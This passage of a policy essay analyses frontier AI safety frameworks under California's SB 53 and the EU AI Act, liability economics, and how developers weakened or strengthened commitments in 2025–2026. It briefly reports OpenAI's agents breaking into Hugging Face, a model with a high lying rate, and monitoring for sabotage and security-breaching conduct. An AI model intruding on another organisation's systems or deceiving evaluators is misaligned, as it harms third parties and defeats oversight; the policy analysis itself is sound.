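- **Thresholds.** The voluntary policy has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. The compliance framework uses tiers for its own, longer list of risks.
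- **Safeguards.** For the lower weapons threshold, the voluntary policy commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as its present ones. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. The compliance framework explains an "approach to mitigations", in Anthropic's words.
- **Pauses.** In the voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations, and both depend on competitors. It must either have a clear lead with a highly capable model or have strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. If Gallagher is right about the tiers, nothing in the compliance framework forces a pause when a model reaches one.
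- **Outside review.** The voluntary policy requires it when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can also request a review. SB 53 requires the compliance framework only to describe how Anthropic uses outside assessors.

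The voluntary policy is full of qualifications. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations that it won't follow alone. In February 2026, two months after the split, Anthropic removed a stricter promise to pause.

SB 53 would not have prevented that change, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal document, because developers can amend their frameworks. Keeping the policy separate from the legal document mattered more before a change, because every borderline test result could lead to a violation while a strict promise is in a legal document.

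Strict thresholds can distort a company's judgment even when breaching them carries no fine. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, but did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A legal penalty would probably have added to that pressure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

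Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for having two documents. It wants the voluntary policy to focus on the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, rather than expand to cover every legal duty. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts new laws that require safety frameworks as a success for the voluntary model Anthropic pioneered. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

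I think this is a good reason to have a separate document, but not to leave the safeguards out of the legal one. A short compliance framework could have incorporated the voluntary policy's main commitments by reference, and California could then have enforced them. The split will also affect the audits that Illinois requires from 2028. Gallagher expects an auditor to find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

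California could narrow the gap by requiring more detail in the legal documents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make as it implements the law.

### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists one published framework each for Google, Meta and xAI. It also lists only one document for Anthropic, so it was compiled too early to show whether the other three split theirs once SB 53 applied. Google has continued to develop its existing framework. In a post that it later updated, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding a new kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", from April 2026.

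xAI provides a warning about precise promises. In August 2025 it set a limit of 50 percent on a test of how often a model lies, and promised not to release a model that exceeded it. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Had SB 53 been in force, with that limit in xAI's legal framework, the Attorney General would have had an unusually simple case.

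Google's framework is worded more loosely, calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test. It first said that the existing evaluations applied, and then that it had carried out more. Proving a violation would have meant arguing about the word "material", which would have been harder than proving one against the company that had committed to a specific number.

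### Whether California's ban on misleading statements reaches voluntary promises

Keeping voluntary commitments in a separate document protects a developer only if no other legal rule applies to that document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply, since a promise to stop development at a certain threshold is a statement about managing risk, wherever the company publishes it. The ban therefore probably covers the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, at least in part.

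But making a misleading statement isn't the same as breaking a promise. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer promises to pause and later decides not to:

- If managers had already decided to ignore the promise when they published it, it was probably misleading from the start.
- If they meant it and then openly replaced it, the exemption probably protects them.
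- If they break it while leaving it on the company's website, the Attorney General could argue that it became misleading once they knew it no longer described what the company did. The law has not settled how a court would treat this case.

For a promise in the legal framework, the Attorney General wouldn't need any of these arguments. Failing to follow the framework is enough.

Anthropic notes in its voluntary policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, not as SB 53 defines it. This probably gives it little protection, because a threat to human existence is also a threat to more than 50 people. To meet the law's definition, the risk would still have to come from a frontier model and arise in one of the ways the law lists. OpenAI may be slightly more exposed, because it writes in its legal document that the two frameworks "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers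 to an appendix of the voluntary one for details on how it approves releases. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had made that appendix part of its legal framework.

The split reduces the legal risk of a strong promise but does not remove it. The FTC could still pursue a false claim in either document. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, which would be easier for an advertisement about safety than for a technical threshold few customers have read. In a lawsuit over an accident, the victim's lawyers could use a broken voluntary policy as evidence that the developer knew what a careful company would do.

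### When compliance protects against lawsuits

Lawsuits can also give a company a reason to exceed the legal minimum. If a company expects to pay for the accidents it causes, each extra unit of safety effort saves it money, and that saving is part of *b* in the basic model. A law that protected every compliant company from lawsuits would remove that part of *b* once a company reached the minimum.

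Shavell (1984) explains in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* why society often does better with both regulation and liability. Fear of lawsuits makes a company careful, but not careful enough if it couldn't afford to pay for the worst accidents or if some victims would never sue. A regulator can demand care in advance, but doesn't know each company's risks well enough to set the right level of care for it.

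Suppose a unit of effort prevents harm worth 4 at a low-risk developer and 10 at a high-risk one. With the cost function from the basic model and *c* = 1, the best effort for society is 4 from the low-risk developer and 10 from the high-risk one. Both developers expect to pay for only 60 percent of the harm they cause, and have no other reason to be careful. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it must set the same minimum for both. The last column shows the loss to society, which is half the square of the gap between a developer's effort and its best level, summed over the two developers.

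| Rule | Low-risk developer's effort | High-risk developer's effort | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 2.4 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Minimum of 7, no liability | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Liability and a minimum of 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Liability and a minimum of 4, with compliance as a full defence | 4 | 4 | 18 |

The best minimum is 7 when the regulator works alone and 4 when liability also applies. It can be lower with liability because liability gives the high-risk developer a reason to do more. Shavell, too, concludes that the best standard is usually lower when liability supplements it. Making compliance a full defence removes that reason, so the developer does only the minimum, which the regulator set low because it expected this developer to do more. A lawmaker who adds a defence should therefore also raise the minimum. In this example, raising it to 7 would bring the loss back down to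 9.

The defence does less damage if liability was already weak. If developers expected to pay for only 10 percent of the harm, even the high-risk developer would choose an effort of 1 without a minimum, and the defence would change nothing at any sensible standard. Liability may be this weak for the worst AI disasters, where the damage could exceed everything a developer owns. It probably matters more for smaller accidents with identifiable victims.

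American courts normally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence that a company was careful, but not as conclusive evidence, so a jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. This gives companies a reason to do more than the law requires. SB 53 leaves that incentive in place because it does not make compliance a defence.

### What happened with medical devices

Congress can change that rule for a whole industry, and did so for some medical devices. In 1996, a doctor treating Charles Riegel inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label, and it burst. Riegel sued, arguing that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the company. A federal statute barred states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones,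 and the Court held that a successful claim under state law would impose such a requirement.

After the ruling, patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for violating the federal requirements. Liability therefore still gives makers a reason to meet those requirements, but no longer much reason to exceed them.

The justification was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the catheter itself, in a type of review that took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker component that the FDA had cleared through a different procedure. For those clearances, the agency spent about 20 hours on average and mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to one already on sale.

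The Court was also less protective of drug makers. In 2006, the FDA had said that its rules on drug labels set both a minimum and a maximum, so states could not demand stronger warnings. The Court gave that view no weight in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). It let a patient's award stand, partly because the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

Frontier AI law involves much less scrutiny than even the FDA's quicker procedure, because no American official has to clear a model before release. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". If lawmakers gave developers who published such documents the same protection that Medtronic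 received, nobody would have tested the developers' models to justify it.

### Compliance as a defence in Europe

Once a formal European standard exists for general-purpose models, providers that follow it will receive the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The AI Office could still rebut that presumption with evidence.

The presumption makes the standard's methods legally safer to use than better ones. A developer that has invented a stronger test may have to show that the test is adequate, while a competitor using the standard test is presumed to comply. The developer could run both tests, at extra cost. An up-to-date standard would reduce this problem, but committees usually write standards more slowly than developers change their models.

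The presumption concerns the AI Act and doesn't determine what a developer owes an injured person. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and AI, covers some injured people's claims. EU countries must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

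Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. There is no matching presumption that a compliant product was safe, so the court takes safety requirements into account but can still find a defect. Compliance is a complete defence only when it caused the defect, for instance because the law required the feature that did the harm. This is close to the combination Shavell recommends, since the law reinforces the minimum standard and firms that meet or exceed it can still be liable.

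The directive also bars courts from finding a product defective solely because its maker or a rival later sold a better one. A developer can therefore introduce stronger safeguards without automatically making its earlier models legally defective.

But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A company that lost money in an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to rely on other laws. In most EU countries, a maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Developers may use that defence often, because researchers understand little about why models misbehave.

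### Federal proposals to override state law

In the United States, the larger uncertainty is whether Congress will pre-empt (override) state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework.

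On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations to pre-empt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that they contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, still described a federal framework that overrides state laws as the government's "stated goal". In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that federal policymakers were still working through the same questions as California.

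The effect on leaders would depend on what Congress overrode. If it removed only SB 53 and similar statutes, developers would no longer risk a state fine for breaking their own frameworks. They might merge their two documents again and promise more in public, but those promises would be enforceable only under general law on deception. Laggards could stop publishing frameworks, unless the EU still required them to write one.

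If Congress also blocked claims for damages under state law, developers would lose a financial reason to do more than the federal minimum. A demanding minimum could make up for some of that loss. A federal law that required only disclosure and shielded companies from lawsuits would come closest to the last row of the table.

Anthropic has argued against such a bargain. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it wrote that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it enacted a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the proposal. Even then, it wanted Congress to override state rules only on specific subjects, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and to leave claims under state statutes and common law intact. Anthropic and its competitors would then face the same federal minimum, and any of them could still have to pay for harm that a more careful developer would have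 prevented.

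## Effort before deadlines and the effect of staged rules

Anthropic and its competitors are arguing about a federal law that Congress hasn't passed. Companies often change their behaviour well before an expected law exists. A company may do more safety work than it would like so that lawmakers don't regulate it, or do more because it wants a law that its rivals will find expensive. It may also do less, to avoid giving lawmakers a high standard to copy. How it behaves after a law passes depends on which of these motives it had and on whether the law has a further stage to come.

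### Doing enough to forestall a law

Economists call early effort of this kind pre-emptive self-regulation, a term unrelated to Congress pre-empting state law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how much to do voluntarily. Campaigners then decide whether organising is worthwhile. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a legal minimum.

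Suppose a campaign would cost $4 million and end in a law requiring 10 units of effort, and campaigners value each unit at $1 million. If the company does only 2 units, the law would add 8 more, so they campaign. If it does 6, the law would add only 4, which are worth no more than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. The company prefers 6 units to 10, so it does 6. The campaigners are no worse off than if they had campaigned for the law, because the other 4 units would have cost them as much as those units are worth.

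If organising gets cheaper, the company has to do more. If a campaign cost $1 million, it would need to do 9 units. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this prediction on toxic releases in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where membership was higher. But people in those states may have put pressure on factories directly, as the neighbours of the pulp mills did, so the result doesn't prove that companies were thinking about future laws.

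Suppose a law passes anyway, requires only 3 units, and leaves campaigners too exhausted to try again. The company no longer gains anything from units 4 to 6, so it drops to 3. This crowding out doesn't depend on customers, costs or anyone's sense of duty. If campaigners could still win a second law, the company would have a reason to stay above 3.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

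Suppose one company has developed a filter that costs it $2 million a year to run, and its rival would have to spend $5 million a year for the same result. If the first company installs the filter voluntarily and its rival does nothing, its annual costs are $2 million higher than its rival's. If a law then requires everyone to match the first company, its costs are $3 million lower. Installing the filter early shows lawmakers that the standard is achievable.

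When the law passes, the company keeps the filter because it now has to. It has little reason to go further unless lawmakers are considering another standard, in which case it may again try to act before it is required to.

### Holding back to avoid a stricter standard

Soviet factory managers had a reason to hide how much they could produce, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A company has the same incentive if a regulator treats its best performance as evidence of how much it can be required to do.

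In the basic model with *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, the leader would choose an effort of 6 every year if left alone. Suppose the regulator will set next year's minimum 2 units above whatever the leader does this year. If the leader does 6 now, it has to do 8 next year, and its payoffs over the two years total 34. If it does 5 now and 7 next year, they total 35, the most it can get. So it does 5 this year, even though 6 would give it a higher payoff this year.

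| Reason for acting before the law | When a final law passes | When a first stage passes and a stricter one may follow |
|---|---|---|
| To forestall a law | Effort falls toward the minimum | Effort stays up while good conduct might still prevent the next stage |
| To burden rivals | The company keeps doing what the law requires | Effort rises ahead of the next standard |
| To avoid a ratchet, by doing less | Effort rises to the level the company prefers | Effort stays down |

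The last column applies only if lawmakers haven't decided on the next stage. If the statute already includes that stage and its date, the company probably can't prevent it by behaving well or soften it by performing poorly. The company can only prepare or lobby for a delay.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a safeguard that a developer invents can become compulsory for that developer because of the Code's "state of the art" principle. But competitors would then have to adopt it too, probably at greater expense, since the inventor has already solved the engineering problems. Developers' fear that a voluntary safeguard will become compulsory is therefore probably strongest when the inventor has no such cost advantage, as with delaying a release by a month, which costs every developer about the same.

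### Why American companies joined a voluntary toxics programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the pledges had no legal force. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined.

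Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested several explanations for joining, using data on just over 300 manufacturers. The clearest explanation was trouble with the regulator. About half the companies in the sample joined, and a company that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. More inspections also made joining more likely.

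These companies seem to have expected lighter treatment in return, and they got it, although the EPA had officially said it would not offer any. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical method, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent.

The evidence that companies were trying to forestall new laws was weaker. Companies were more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members. A 10 percent increase in Sierra Club membership was also associated with roughly 3 percent lower releases, although that estimate was only marginally significant. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to impress consumers.

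Companies in more concentrated industries released less. That fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs, but a few large companies can also coordinate more easily to prevent a law. The finding therefore supports both motives about equally.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that it cut participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, with most of the effect in the first year. An earlier study put the reduction below 19 percent. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2012) found that participation was unrelated to the decline. Companies that were already planning cuts had little to lose by joining, and the estimates depend heavily on how researchers correct for that.

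If Innes and Sam are right, enforcement of existing rules made companies do more than those rules required. Something similar could happen in Europe, where the Commission has offered more trust to developers that sign the Code. But the EPA rewarded the extra effort with fewer inspections, and the AI Office would take a bigger risk by doing the same. The EPA could still track the releases that companies reported for each chemical every year, whereas the AI Office has no comparable measure of what signatories do once it stops questioning them.

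### Banks were early and many companies were late for the GDPR

International regulators agreed on the Basel III capital rules in 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave banks until January 2019 to meet them in full. By then, a bank had to hold common equity, mainly shareholders' money, of at least 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and the largest banks had to hold more. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote the rules, reported that all large international banks in its survey met the final level in June 2015, three and a half years early.

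Companies, by comparison, had two years to prepare for the GDPR before it applied in May 2018. The privacy company TrustArc surveyed firms about a month after the deadline, and only a fifth said they complied. About a quarter hadn't started putting the rules into practice. TrustArc sells compliance services, so it had an interest in finding companies unprepared, but the inspections of consent banners a year later suggest its figures were roughly right.

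The most likely reason for the difference is that outsiders could measure the banks' progress. Investors could calculate each bank's ratio under the final rules and compare it with its competitors', so a bank that planned to use all eight years looked weak from the start. Nobody could calculate how close a retailer was to complying with the GDPR, so a retailer could save money by waiting without looking any worse than one that prepared.

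But the banks had other reasons to hurry. They wanted to rebuild capital after the crisis, and supervisors didn't always give them the full eight years. European authorities told large banks to reach 9 percent by mid-2012, under a looser definition of capital, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests put pressure on American banks. The Basel record therefore overstates how much banks would have done for a distant deadline alone.

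Published safety frameworks are a little like the banks' ratios, since anyone can see whether a developer has one and compare it with others. The quality of a developer's tests and of its model-weight security is more like a retailer's data protection, which outsiders can't easily see, so developers have much less reason to improve it before a regulator can check.

### The EU's year without fines

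The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply a year before the AI Office can enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes that year as a time for companies to adapt. Most large Western developers signed the Code even though nobody could yet fine them for ignoring the Act. That is more than experience with the GDPR would suggest, but signing takes little effort compared with doing what the Code describes.

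There is less evidence on whether developers' practices changed. In July 2026, a few weeks before the fines became possible, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Developers already had a duty to report serious incidents, so either this one didn't qualify under the Act or the duty hadn't worked. Either way, a year of dialogue had not given the AI Office the information Benifei thought it should have had.

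The regulators also needed the year. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers took effect. National governments were further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for the Act, a step due in August 2025.

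Partly because of that delay, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules less than a month before many of them would have applied, so companies that had prepared on time could have waited.

Suppose complying with a rule costs $10 million if a company starts early and $13 million if it rushes at the end. If lawmakers postpone the rule, a company that waited can use the finished technical standards and comply for $6 million. Waiting is cheaper on average once the chance of a postponement exceeds about 43 percent. A company that puts the chance at 20 percent would start early, but after one postponement it might put the chance of another at 50 percent and wait.

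This lesson applies mainly to companies that use AI in hiring, credit or education. Frontier developers have little reason yet to expect a reprieve, because the same amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. It also added a new ban, which showed that lawmakers were willing to tighten the Act as well as delay it.

Companies will still sign up early when a deadline looks firm. By 31 July 2026, two days before the EU's rules on labelling AI-made content took effect, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Even here, lawmakers gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

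### From voluntary commitments to statutes

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to have such frameworks.

If the companies made these promises to forestall regulation, the plan failed, though it might well have worked. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials in the United States. All three groups became less interested in strict government rules after learning about a fairly modest voluntary environmental programme, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

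Some of the people behind the AI frameworks wanted them to lead to regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, hoped that practices would become easier to require by law once several large developers had adopted them. Lawmakers could treat the voluntary practices as a minimum and add to them if political support for regulation turned out to be strong. Otherwise, the practices might be the best anyone could get.

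What happened was somewhere between the two. Lawmakers made the frameworks compulsory, but not the boldest promise in some early ones, the conditional pause.

If lawmakers require what leading companies already do, as Karnofsky hopes, a developer that dislikes regulation also has a reason to hold back, because every new voluntary practice may become a duty. Nobody has shown that a developer withheld a safeguard for this reason, but it would be hard to detect, because outsiders don't see the safeguards a company decides not to introduce. The resulting duties have been fairly light so far, since American lawmakers have mostly required developers to describe what they do.

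California's legislators also weakened SB 53 as it went through. According to the California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of internal use assessments with confidential summaries. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that became important in 2026.

### Does a weak law make a stronger one more likely?

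A weak law can help a stronger one pass by giving lawmakers information, staff and a text to amend. It can also hinder a stronger law by satisfying the public or letting companies argue that more rules would duplicate existing ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the evidence on which effect is larger and found it inconclusive. Its best source was a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. The effect was inconsistent and sometimes reversed. Even if it were consistent, we could infer little about legislatures from it, because their members change and answer to voters and lobbyists.

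The review supports weak laws anyway, partly because safety tests and whistleblowers can reveal dangers and so build support for stricter laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, though they say it should not be "the final chapter". They argue that legislating early may entrench bad rules but waiting leaves the public exposed, and that a law designed to produce evidence eases this dilemma.

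OpenAI has used existing rules to argue against new ones. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's voluntary Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both.

A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major developer to call for changes to the act. In a post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI said the law should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

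The request would have closed much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed, and made compulsory some of the safeguards OpenAI was already paying for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rival without those safeguards could move faster, and an amendment would remove that advantage. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that they might also be necessary.

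The moat argument is weaker than it seems for start-ups, because SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from its heavier duties and OpenAI wants federal safety rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. Among OpenAI's competitors, other large developers that monitor their training less would have the most to lose. Making them spend more on monitoring would help OpenAI, but it would also make the public safer if the monitoring works.

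OpenAI may instead have hoped that a narrow amendment would prevent a broader one, but its other positions make that less likely. In *The AI policy window is open* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory federal requirements and supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. He wanted states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could then adopt, but wrote that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

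OpenAI's support had required little of it by then. California's legislature finishes its session on 31 August in even-numbered years, so the request on SB 53 left ten days to pass an amendment. Lehane endorsed four other California bills in a post on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them. Newsom signed two of them, both on AI auditing, the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A third, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, became law three weeks later, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). None of those three requires a frontier developer to do more safety work on its models.

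SB 53 may have helped change OpenAI's position, since asking for an amendment is easier than asking for a new law. But the attack and the growing abilities of OpenAI's models explain the change at least as well. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Even if California had passed nothing in 2025, the same events would have increased demand for regulation, perhaps for a stricter law than SB 53.

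The evidence from other states is also inconclusive. With California's law as a model, New York dropped its own audit requirement and Illinois added one. New York's legislature seems to have accepted California's weak law as sufficient, and Illinois's seems to have built on it.

The most important evidence for strengthening SB 53 is the Hugging Face attack, which the public learned about because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The law did not require a report to the state. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the fixes California needed. Until California improves reporting, the case for a stricter law will depend partly on what developers choose to disclose, and a developer that fears a stricter law has a reason to disclose less.

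## What frontier developers have done since the rules began to apply

Since August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, frontier developers have weakened some of their safety commitments and strengthened others. The table lists the main changes that became public, with each company's explanation. The companies dispute that the first three changes weakened their commitments.

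| Date | Developer | Direction | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI | Down | Released a model that failed its own honesty limit | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Down | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |
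| February 2026 | Google | Down | Updated Deep Think without publishing a new risk evaluation | The evaluation of the underlying model still applied |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Down | Dropped its promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready | Pausing alone would not help while competitors continued |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Up | Began publishing regular Risk Reports | A similar report in 2025 had helped it understand and explain the risks |
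| July 2026 | OpenAI | Up | Paused staff access to a long-running model | The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Up | Paused some training for two weeks and monitored far more of it | The Hugging Face intrusion and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Up | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standard |
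| November 2026 | Anthropic | Up | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The reductions in voluntary safety measures all came before March 2026. Apart from the Risk Reports, companies announced all the increases after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What Anthropic changed in its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023 and was the first of its kind. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

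In May 2025, the company activated the third set, ASL-3, for its most capable models. It includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for model weights. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, kept these protections but removed or weakened much of what was supposed to follow them. GovAI lists the main losses:

- **The pause.** Anthropic no longer implies that it will stop whenever it can't keep risk acceptable. It promises a delay only in the two situations described earlier, both of which depend on competitors.
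- **Safeguards planned in advance.** The old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, and the new one does so only for the next level.
- **Security against states.** Protecting model weights from theft by capable states is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- **An early threshold for automated research.** Anthropic had promised a written case that it had contained the risks once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold is much higher: a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.
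- **Nuclear and radiological risks.** The new policy leaves them out without explanation.

Anthropic also kept the executive who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and the yearly outside check on whether it follows the main procedures.

The most important addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, it assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why the company decided to proceed. It includes models used only by staff if those models pose significant extra risk. GovAI notes that the contents resemble what SB 53 and the Code of Practice already require developers to send to regulators, so much of the analysis is probably compliance work, but publishing it is voluntary.

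Anthropic also added a threshold for sabotage by its own models and a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal is to build largely automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is similar.

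### Why Anthropic said it made the change

Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Firstpost.

The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments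 to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to do that.

Anthropic also wanted to stop the threat of a forced pause from putting pressure on its staff to declare models below the thresholds. German banks had a similar incentive to report low risk, but Anthropic had created its incentive itself.

Anthropic said it had introduced ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost but might be unable to do the same for higher levels. It cited RAND research that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

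How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which GovAI had already thought unlikely. The old policy also had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

But a promise with an escape clause can still affect behaviour. Anthropic would have had to invoke the clause in public, and GovAI thinks this would have caused a stronger reaction than admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release. It concludes that the change makes a release with unacceptable risk more likely. It also suggests promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, including minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals.

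Anthropic also now starts with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. If every developer adopted the new approach, all of them could stay at the lower level, each waiting for another to move first.

### Three disputed releases

The case against OpenAI, Google and xAI comes mainly from Gallagher, whose organisation looks for broken safety promises and so is more likely to find retreats than improvements.

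OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether the model could act alone for long periods, which OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework's wording was not ambiguous.

Google told the Midas Project that its Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had already evaluated. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, the public used the new model for a week before Google published its safety documentation.

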